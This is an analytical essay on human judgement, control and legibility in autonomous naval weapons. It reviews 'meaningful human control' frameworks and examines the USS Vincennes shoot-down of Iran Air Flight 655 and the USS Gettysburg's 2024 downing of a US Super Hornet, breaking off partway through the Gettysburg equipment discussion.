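# Human judgement and legibility in autonomous weapons at sea: what reviewable human control requires

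## What it means to control an autonomous weapon and to review that control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without action by a human operator. The US defence department and the International Committee of the Red Cross both use a version of this definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it covers weapons militaries have had for decades, including missiles that home on enemy radars, missile interception systems and even landmines. Navies already own many such weapons. They are also acquiring uncrewed vessels (surface or underwater craft with nobody aboard), which a person may steer remotely or which may run on their own software.

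Public argument about autonomous weapons mostly concerns whether a human is in control. Once something has gone wrong, it also matters whether the human's decision is reviewable, meaning that someone else can establish what the person decided, on what information, and what else they could have done. A navy can have control without reviewability, for instance when a competent officer makes a sound decision but no evidence of it survives.

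### From radar contact to missile

The work that a machine might take over is easiest to see on a crewed warship. *The Detect-to-Engage Sequence*, a US Navy training text, puts the reader in the place of a cruiser's Tactical Action Officer, who stands watch over the ship's weapons in the combat information center, a room full of displays. The ship is about 300 nautical miles off an unfriendly country, Nation Q, and the battle group commander has declared hostilities probable.

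Suppose the cruiser carries Aegis, the combat system that links radar, computers and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. The first ship with Aegis entered service in 1983. The US Navy says the Aegis radar automatically detects and tracks more than 100 objects at a time.

A radar echo may come from an aircraft, but rain, land and jamming produce echoes too, so the software looks for successive returns that behave like one moving object. It then opens a track, which is the combat system's running record of that object, with a number, a position, a course and an assumed identity. Several sensors may have detected the same object, and according to NAVSEA, the US Navy command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, Aegis merges their data into a single track file. From then on, the officers mostly work from the track. If the software has combined two aircraft into one track, or split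 one aircraft into two tracks, the mistake affects every later step.

The ship next tries to identify the aircraft by transmitting a radio query and listening for a coded reply, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). A valid military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its transponder may be off or broken, or may not answer that kind of query. Officers therefore also consider the aircraft's speed, height, course, distance from airline routes and radar emissions, and whether the pilot responds to radio warnings.

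In the training scenario, the signs suggest an attack aircraft. The Tactical Action Officer announces an intention to engage, selects a surface-to-air missile and informs the commander responsible for air defence, who raises the warning to red, meaning that an attack is in progress. A computer predicts where the missile will meet the target, the system reports that it has locked on, and the officer authorises release. Afterwards the crew judges whether the shot worked and whether to fire again. The crew may have very little time for these steps. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers 100 nautical miles in about three minutes, and the ship may not detect it until it is closer.

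By the time the officer decides, software has already determined which echoes count as an object and has often suggested what the object is. Anyone who reviews the decision needs to know what the officer's screen showed and what sensor data and processing produced that display.

### Approving, supervising, setting limits

Designers usually give people one of three jobs in this chain. A person may approve each attack, in which case the software proposes a target and nothing fires until someone agrees. A person may supervise a system that fires by itself and have the power to stop it. Or a person may only set limits beforehand, such as the kinds of target, the area and the hours of operation, and leave the weapon to work within them. Weapons that fire under supervision or within preset limits are autonomous by the definition above, but weapons that wait for approval are not.

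Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, discuss these arrangements using a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The remaining levels of the scale leave the choice of target to a human, with or without suggestions from software. Amoroso and Tamburrini find that approval is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, so the human may end up only saying yes. Supervision is open to the same bias, and it can become a formality as weapons get faster. They still accept supervision for purely defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles, where approving every shot would put the ship at serious risk.

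Preset limits work well for targets whose locations commanders know in advance, but poorly in changing situations. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can patrol an area for hours in search of targets. Civilians may enter the area during that time. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject this use of preset limits unless the area and time were so restricted that every targeting decision could still be traced reliably to a human.

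They propose that humans choose the targets by default, unless states agree that some class of weapon or use needs less human control. They suggest that approval alone might be enough on the high seas when poor communications rule out closer control, because they treat the high seas as a fully structured environment. That seems generous. The open ocean holds fewer civilians than a city, but merchant ships and fishing boats cross it, and much naval fighting happens near coasts and straits, where there are many more of these vessels.

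### Judgement, control and legibility

Human judgement, in this debate, is a person's assessment of whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and what precautions are feasible. Anyone planning an attack must make these assessments under the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Control is the power to act on that judgement by starting, limiting, changing or stopping the attack.

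Human judgement and human control can exist separately. An officer ashore may correctly conclude that an uncrewed boat is closing on a ferry but have no working radio link to the boat. Another officer may have an excellent link but not know what the boat is closing on. Governments care which term they commit to. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", while states at the United Nations have negotiated over both terms.

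A monograph from the US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and to define appropriate judgement throughout the engagement process, so that commanders at different levels have guidance. This is sensible for review because, when a weapon works inside preset limits, nearly all the judgement happens before launch. An investigator who examines only the last minute of an engagement will find no human decision.

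People need information to exercise judgement when they use complex software, and several overlapping terms describe that need. Legibility is how readily a trained officer can tell what the system has perceived, what it will do and why, in time to use the answer. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, as quoted in a commentary by Scharre (2023), requires interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to give transparent feedback on the system's status. Traceability is the recording and keeping of inputs, outputs and behaviour, so that someone can later reconstruct an event such as a track's symbol changing from unknown to hostile. Explainability is the possibility of understanding why the software chose "hostile" and not something else.

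A system can easily have one of these without the others. A ship could store every radar return and keystroke but show its officers only a red symbol. A crude rule, such as treating anything fast and closing as hostile, is easy to understand and explain, but an investigator will have nothing to examine if nobody saves the data. Engineers might need weeks to work out what influenced a neural network's output. Their findings may improve the next version, but they come too late for an officer who has three minutes to decide.

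### Before, during and after

Some review happens before anyone uses the weapon. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, member states must determine whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The lawyers need to know what the sensors identify as a target, how the weapon behaved in tests and where it failed. *Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes*, by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, proposes that these national reviews should also check for adequate human control. Approving a particular mission is a narrower decision, for which a commander needs to know how the weapon behaves in the waters where it will operate, what traffic to expect, how long it will run unattended and whether anyone can switch it off.

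During an attack, the reviewer is the supervisor, who needs a live picture of the situation, a working link to the weapon and enough time to stop the attack after understanding what is happening. Legibility matters most at this stage, because a complete archive does not help a supervisor who cannot read the display.

An investigator depends on surviving records of the sensor data, the software's outputs, what the screens displayed, and what people ordered and when. The investigator also needs the earlier test results and mission orders to establish what the commander had reason to expect of the weapon, and therefore what else the commander could have done. Someone has to arrange to keep all these records before anyone knows they will matter.

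### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control", the best known in this field, grew out of a dispute about British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, but a Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that an unmanned aircraft firing based on data from its own sensors could be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of human control by itself rules out very little.

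The group asked for *meaningful* control over *individual attacks* and gave three requirements. First, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a given object as a target, the mission and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group observed that shipboard anti-missile systems attack automatically when preset indicators appear, and that the argument for their lawfulness is that the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long the systems run. It also noted that Britain kept both its weapon reviews and its rules of engagement from the public, so outsiders must rely on the government's account of them.

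Seven months later, Article 36 published a memorandum for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). It contains the field's standard example of empty control, in which a person presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. It also discusses munitions that search an area for a heat signature, which a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match as well as an armoured vehicle. If the area is small and the time short, a commander can be expected to know what else is there. The same reasoning applies to a boat that searches for targets by their radar size and speed.

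The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping "over individual attacks" from the phrase, so that control might refer to the whole weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Article 36 (2016) described the idea as a way to structure a debate, not as its conclusion. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) still found no universally accepted definition, although their own account combines understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility.

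### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will, which holds that people are responsible for an act when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. If a weapon is part of the mechanism through which a commander acts, two necessary conditions follow.

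One condition is tracking, in a sense unrelated to radar tracks. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is whether its behaviour would have changed in the right way had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

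The other, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who is in a position to understand both what the system can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. The same person must be able to understand both. If programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the military's business, while commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine, nobody qualifies. The two philosophers doubt that current training and procedures are enough to produce such a person. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to weigh before deployment, including the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that particular battlespace and its resistance to enemy tampering.

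A hypothetical uncrewed patrol boat guards a harbour mouth and is allowed to fire on attack craft. It fires on armed boats and spares fishermen, and would do so under any mix of traffic the harbour is likely to see. The contractor's engineers know that its software becomes unreliable in rough seas, but they consider targeting the navy's responsibility. The commander accepts full responsibility but wrongly believes that the boat works in any weather. Tracking therefore holds, but tracing fails because nobody both understands the boat's limits and accepts responsibility for its targeting. The harbour is sheltered and the sea stays calm, so nothing goes wrong and nobody discovers the failure.

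In another case, both the software and the commander are different. This boat treats any small craft approaching at speed as an attacker. The commander knows this from the test reports, closes the harbour to traffic and signs the order expecting to answer for it. A lifeboat then comes in fast with survivors aboard, and the boat fires. The commander would want to spare the lifeboat because of the survivors, but the boat cannot respond to that reason, so tracking fails. Tracing still holds because the commander responsible for the outcome understood the weapon and their own role.

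The verdict would change if the commander did not mind killing survivors. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a weapon that carries out an unlawful attack just as its commander wishes meets both conditions for control, and the commander is culpable. Control in this sense makes it fair to blame someone for the attack but does not make the attack lawful.

Tracing, which requires a person with the right understanding, also differs from traceability, which requires records. The second commander satisfies tracing even if the only log sinks with the boat, though an investigator might then struggle to prove it. The philosophers touch on this problem when they ask that a system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, but their condition doesn't specify what would count as a demonstration.

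### Can the conditions be added up?

A group of researchers has since turned ideas of this kind into a number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, wrote about state cyber weapons, but the arithmetic would apply as well to a boat. They score a weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and take a weighted sum:

control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

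The understanding score is high when someone has characterised the weapon's behaviour across the conditions of its use, and the prediction score is high when the deploying state can list the targets in advance. Override gets the highest score if a designated operator can abort at any moment. The time score depends on how long after an action becomes visible it becomes irreversible. Audit scores 0 if no log of individual actions survives the operation, and 1 if the logs survive and a body outside the deploying unit can review them.

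The threshold a weapon must meet depends on the target. It is 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target in the set really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, for which the paper uses 15. At π = 0.85, the threshold is 0.875. A weapon that scores zero on audit and full marks on everything else gets 0.90, which is enough to pass.

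Nayak and colleagues recognise that a high total can hide a weak component. In their example, a weapon with 0.60 for override and perfect marks elsewhere totals 0.88 and passes, although its override is far too weak. They therefore require a check of each component alongside the total, and a weapon with no log fails that check. They also call the weights illustrative. Using their rubric, they scored eleven past cyber operations between 0.19 and 0.66, all below the pass mark, and gave an invented, well-governed defensive system 0.91. Three instances of a language model, applying the same rubric independently, gave the invented system 0.80 to 0.82, which fails. Where public reports gave no information, the researchers gave the lowest mark. This makes failure more likely, although they describe it as working against their finding that every real case fails. Giving the lowest mark also treats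 a secret log as no log, which would matter for any navy.

A further problem at sea is that the formula demands the least record-keeping when the commander is most confident that the targets are not civilian. Suppose a commander believes that even the most doubtful target has only a one in ten chance of being civilian. The threshold falls to 0.35, which a weapon could reach with a perfect abort function and a middling score for time, even if nobody understood it or could predict its behaviour and it kept no log. The component check would hardly help, since it would now require only 0.1 on audit. Yet after a mistaken attack, an investigator would want to examine the commander's belief about the target.

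There is a decent case for adding up the scores on the different conditions. The conditions come in degrees, and requiring full marks on all of them would rule out shipboard missile defences, which leave operators very little time and which few people want to ban. Better understanding and prediction can reasonably make up for some of the lost time, because all three reduce the chance of a wrong attack. An audit log can help investigators establish what happened, but it cannot stop an attack in progress. An override does not provide that record, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on the other.

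Even among the preventive conditions, strength in one can only partly make up for weakness in another. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) describes elements that depend on one another. Awareness of the weapon and its surroundings informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, and prediction depends on both that awareness and those limits. Without awareness, an abort function loses most of its value because the operator has no way of knowing when to use it, but it would still add the full 0.30 to the sum.

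Requiring a minimum for each condition, while allowing trade-offs above it, fits these points better than looking only at the total across conditions. The minimum for override is difficult to set because a vehicle deep under water may be beyond recall for hours, so any serious minimum would forbid it to attack on its own. If that minimum were waived, reviewable control would depend entirely on what people understood and predicted before launch, and on whatever record comes back.

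## USS Vincennes, 1988: the ship's record against the crew's account

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them, but the ship's Aegis computers had recorded the aircraft climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it.

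A captain decided to fire, so the attack was not autonomous. But he relied on information that software had assembled and other people had read out to him. Enough of the data survived for investigators to compare what he was told with what the ship's computers contained.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, and its findings, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), are usually called the Fogarty report. A courier took the ship's data tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia, which sent back its first results on 8 July, and Fogarty's team then fitted the crew's testimony to them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, ran a separate inquiry. It concluded that the airliner's crew held the right licences and that nothing suggested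 they were unfit to fly (*Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation*, reprinted 1989).

### Seven minutes

That morning the Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, were fighting speedboats of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in the Strait of Hormuz. The two ships opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time (some accounts give times half an hour earlier). The Airbus took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17, from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used.

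The cruiser's radar detected the airliner at once, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. An operator labelled the new track "unknown, assumed enemy", as regional guidance prescribed for every track originating in Iran. The airliner's transponder was replying to IFF queries with the code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. According to the tapes, the main system never received any other code from it.

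A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the US Navy's history office, attributes this partly to the darkness of the room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

At 10:20, with the aircraft 34 miles away, the identification supervisor announced a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. The code was 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Another crew member then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. The supervisor had read the code on a separate IFF box. When an operator selected an aircraft, the box was set to receive replies from that aircraft's current distance, but the setting did not change as the aircraft moved. The supervisor had left the box set to a point near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, on a day when atmospheric conditions carried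 signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

A minute later the crew told their headquarters in Bahrain that they intended to shoot at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. The admiral there agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and could not check the identification. At about the same time, an officer who had watched the track slowly climb stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

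The Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings, but some were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer. ICAO found that only one request for identification was coded for the airliner, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. ICAO also found that the ship could not hear the pilot talk to air traffic control.

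Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. He wanted to shoot before it came much closer than 10 miles, since Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 13 miles and he might need a second shot. The altitudes he received were correct until 10:23:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the Tactical Information Coordinator, a petty officer calling out the aircraft's range and altitude over an internal voice circuit, began to report that it was descending.

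Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. According to the Fogarty report's timings, two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, at 13,500 feet and 8 miles from the ship. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

### What the tapes held and what people remembered

The table sets the tape data beside what members of the crew reported at the time or later told Fogarty.

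| Time and distance | Ship's tapes | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17, 47 miles | 900 feet; Mode III code 6760 | The identification supervisor remembered Mode III code 6675 |
| 10:20, 34 miles | 6,160 feet, climbing; still only code 6760 | The supervisor reported Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14 |
| 10:22, 25 to 20 miles | 8,400 feet, rising to 10,000 | One operator remembered 12,000 feet and then a descent |
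| 10:23, 15 miles | 11,000 feet | The coordinator remembered 11,000 feet, an air controller 7,700 |
| 10:24, 10 miles, launch | 12,950 feet at 385 knots, climbing | The supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at 445 knots, descending |

Several people gave the airliner's altitude as 7,800 feet. It did pass through that height as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty used this to explain one operator's recollection. It may also explain the others, if people saw the number on their consoles and later remembered seeing it before the launch. It cannot explain the whole error, because the coordinator and others testified that reports of a descent went out before Rogers fired.

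The crew's version reached the public first. That evening the ship reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots, with a military code. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the press that it had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times, in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, later compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them. Without the tapes, the main evidence against the Vincennes crew's account would have been the memories of sailors on the frigate USS Sides.

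Investigators could reconstruct the button presses at many consoles, but they could not extract the data from the display system, so they could not determine what Rogers, his air-warfare officer or his Tactical Action Officer had done at theirs. Fogarty built his timeline from tapes, statements, testimony and logs, and he lists no recording of the internal voice circuits. The false reports of a descent were passed by voice to an officer whose console actions could not be recovered. Although the tapes show what the aircraft did in the last half-minute, testimony is the only evidence of what the captain was told during that time.

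### How the ship displayed altitude

The senior officers faced four screens, each 42 inches square. A symbol marked each track, with a line showing its course and speed, and operators could add a short label such as "F-14". The screens could not display altitude in real time.

To find an aircraft's altitude, an officer had to select its symbol at a console and read a small text display called the character readout. The Fogarty report lists the readout's contents as track number, identity, grid position, course, speed, altitude, IFF replies, tracking quality, bearing and range. The list includes no rate of climb and no sign for up or down. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, the officer therefore had to remember one altitude reading and compare it with a later one.

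General George Crist, who headed the regional command and reviewed Fogarty's findings, wrote that a quick look at the readout would have shown the air-warfare officer that the altitude was increasing. Anyone who heard that the aircraft was descending from 11,000 feet and then read 12,000 would have known that something was wrong, but the officer had no reason to look unless he already doubted the report. The officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Rogers did not normally use his own readout, because he thought his operators read theirs better, and he had his console and large screen set to follow the speedboats.

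Crowe came closer to treating this as a design problem. After seeing a mock-up of the Aegis displays, he recommended that the Navy look at ways to mark a track as "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. He also wanted the most important data shown there, so that the captain and his assistants would not have to keep looking between displays.

The display was not legible enough for the crew to read in the time they had, because the first false report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Consoles within a few feet of the captain showed the correct altitude throughout, but he still believed the report. Fogarty used the recorded altitude data to establish within a month that the report had been wrong.

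### The second aircraft

Rogers later offered another explanation, that the crew had read their displays correctly but looked up the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes had first given the airliner the track number 4474. The Sides, 18 miles away, was also tracking it and reported it as 4131 over Link 11, the radio link the ships used to share tracks. Aegis matched both numbers to one aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators.

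The fullest version of what Rogers believed happened next is in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis that draws on interviews with him. In this account, a destroyer outside the Gulf happened to assign track number 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, and a British warship then brought that track into the link the Vincennes was using. As the airliner reached 20 miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and told him the aircraft was at 12,000 feet, descending at 459 knots.

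One entry on the tapes supports part of this. At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so a second aircraft had taken over the number. Dotterway also plotted the crew's recollections against the tapes. Most of the altitudes they remembered from before 10:22 fit the airliner, but many of the later ones are thousands of feet too low. Two men remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the second aircraft's 448, although the airliner never exceeded 385.

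The speeds are the best evidence for Rogers's explanation. The altitudes fit less well, because the low figures cluster around 7,800 feet and the jet was at 11,900 when the operator looked. A single reading also cannot show that the jet was descending. The coordinator remembered calling out range and altitude at every mile from 11 miles inwards, but a readout for the jet would have shown a range of about a hundred miles. The timing is also a problem, because the system dropped 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked it up, no later than about 10:23:45 by the report's times, and the altitudes reaching Rogers were still correct then.

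Another objection, from a 1993 case study published by the US Naval Institute, is that the second 4474 appeared after Rogers had announced that he would shoot at 20 miles, so it cannot have caused his initial decision. That is true, but he then held his fire, and a wrong answer at 20 miles could still have affected his decision a minute and a half later.

Fogarty found that no track crossover had occurred, on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That does not rule out confusion over the reuse of 4474. Cox nevertheless presents the A-6 story as established fact and cites the Fogarty report as one of his two sources. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the unannounced change of track number created a risk of confusion and may have misled someone at 10:22. This does not account for the coordinator's later reports.

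### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They arrived after the formal hearing had closed. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator, once convinced that he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The medical team called this "scenario fulfillment".

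Several circumstances could have produced such an effect. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and one of the ship's two main guns had jammed. The captain ordered hard turns to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. But Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator might simply have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Crowe conceded that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the reports of a descent with the data. Scenario fulfilment is a reasonable guess about the coordinator's thinking, but the tapes cannot confirm it.

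Expectation does not explain why nobody stopped the error. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer into a seat beside him and left a less experienced man, who had not finished qualifying, to coordinate the air picture. The better officer also had to speak to headquarters by radio about both the boats and the aircraft. So many people were using the main internal voice circuit that it degraded, and the crew had to switch between two circuits. Crist thought that the change of seats had removed a double check. Dotterway went further, arguing that stress mattered less than the lack of anything in the organisation or equipment to correct a mistake after it was made. Both explanations can be true, since expectation might have caused the coordinator's error and the missing checks might have let it reach the captain.

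The reviewers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still closing, had not answered and had come from a military airfield. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied solely on the computer's information. He also found that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that no American had been negligent. The finding about Aegis addresses whether the equipment broke down, but not whether its designers had given officers a usable display.

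### The view from the Sides

Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, was watching the same track. He too had been told that it was an F-14, but he judged it no threat to his ship because it was climbing and fairly slow, it emitted no radar signals, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. Members of his crew recognised the transponder code as that of a commercial flight and say they told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. In the US Naval Institute study, Carlson recalls assuming that the captain of an Aegis cruiser "must know something I don't know", and he accepts some responsibility for not speaking up.

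Carlson's judgement shows that a trained officer could reach a better answer from the data. It is less clear that the display made the difference, because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, and Carlson was not in a gunfight or being told that it was diving.

Carlson objected mainly to how the Vincennes came to have so little time. According to the US Naval Institute study, Rogers had been steaming at top speed for half an hour in pursuit of the boats, after one of them fired near his helicopter. The helicopter's pilot admitted under oath that he had flown closer to the boats than his orders allowed. If Rogers had approached more slowly, or left the boats alone, he might have had time to sort out the air picture. Fogarty's report concentrates on the final minutes, and neither he nor the senior officers who endorsed it examined the decisions that had left the crew so little time. Crowe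 blamed Iran for starting the surface battle and letting an airliner fly into it. According to the study, however, neither the airliner's pilot nor the tower could have known about the fight.

Stress does not explain the earlier decisions well, since Rogers made them over a longer period and while in radio contact with headquarters. Investigators who examined events only from 10:17 onward would find a captain with few good options and would miss several of the choices that had put him in that position.

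### What changed, and what stayed hidden

Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that had labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. Fogarty recommended that the Vincennes strengthen the air coordinator's position and relieve the air-warfare officer of his radio duties. He also asked the head of the Navy to consider adding altitude to the large screens, to find a way to make the IFF box follow the selected aircraft, and to include targets imitating airliners in missile exercises. He proposed that warnings quote the aircraft's transponder code, so that pilots would know which aircraft was being addressed. Crist rejected that wording because he thought the existing revision was adequate.

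The Navy took up Fogarty's call for research on stress in 1990, when it began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Psychologists and engineers studied how officers handled ambiguous aircraft in simulated combat information centres. Fogarty had suggested a psychological profile for people who work in such rooms. TADMUS also developed team training and a prototype display that plotted an aircraft's recent movements and listed the evidence for and against its being hostile, so it treated the mistake as partly a problem of design.

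Nobody was punished. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist overruled him and gave the air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to check what he passed to the captain. The Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Rogers stayed in command and later received the Legion of Merit.

The published report also left out that the Vincennes had crossed into Iranian territorial waters before it opened fire on the boats. Cox confirms that the government initially removed this. Crowe had said at first that the ship was in international waters. According to the US Naval Institute study, ICAO's report of December 1988 placed it well inside Iran's waters, using navigation data that American naval officers had supplied. Iran made the location part of its case when it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989.

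According to the study, the investigation report also left out the time when the boats turned towards the Vincennes, which the tapes had recorded. At 10:09 Iranian time the Vincennes told headquarters that the boats were closing, and at 10:11 it received permission to fire. In 1992 Crowe told a congressional committee that the boats had turned towards the cruiser at 10:12. Before then, the distance may have been shrinking only because the Vincennes was chasing them. For four years, anyone outside the government who wanted to judge whether the boats had been attacking the cruiser had to do so without the time of the turn.

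## USS Gettysburg, 2024: a cruiser shoots down an American aircraft

Early on 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser then fired at a second Super Hornet, missed, and nearly fired at a third. Its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed rebels in Yemen.

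The Gettysburg carried Aegis, as the Vincennes did in 1988, and on both ships the captain decided to fire. The Vincennes had tracked the Iranian airliner correctly, but several of the systems that should have identified the Super Hornets to the Gettysburg's crew had been failing for weeks.

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's command investigation. The Navy published the official findings on 4 December 2025, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) and a redacted version of the report.

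### The night of the shoot-down

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) has the fullest published timeline. It puts the two launches at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, or about 2:25 a.m. local time. Other accounts differ by about half an hour.

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier strike group, but it had rejoined the group in the Red Sea only days earlier and took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen. The air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's defence plan, and the plan did not reach every unit.

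The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the crew expected. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders also reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him, and he called his superiors to object.

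According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a new shift was taking over in the combat information center as the jets returned, and the crew had reduced the radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. The ship's IFF and the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead both malfunctioned. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg came to believe all the friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team decided they were cruise missiles.

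The crew of the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

The second launch came 92 seconds after the first, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). The pilot of the second jet lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. The cruiser's crew were about to engage a third jet when someone on board yelled "abort".

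Investigators treated the firing as Hodges's decision, though his superiors could have overruled him. A strike group works by "command by negation", in which subordinate commanders act on their own authority unless the admiral, or the battle watch captain standing in for the admiral, forbids it. For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire.

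### Equipment

Friendly aircraft can identify themselves in more than one way. Mode 5, the encrypted military form of IFF, accepts replies only from friendly units. Aircraft also automatically broadcast their position and identity over Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets.

IFF and Link 16 were both unreliable on the Gettysburg. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the investigators' list of IFF faults, which includes out-of-date replies, missing Mode 5 replies and tracks that spiralled. Link 16 had dropped out repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening, but it came back more than two hours before the first launch. Business Insider, in a report carried by Ubiratã Online, said the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system early in the deployment. The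 Aviationist, however, reported that no mechanical failures contributed, which could be right only if software faults do not count as mechanical.

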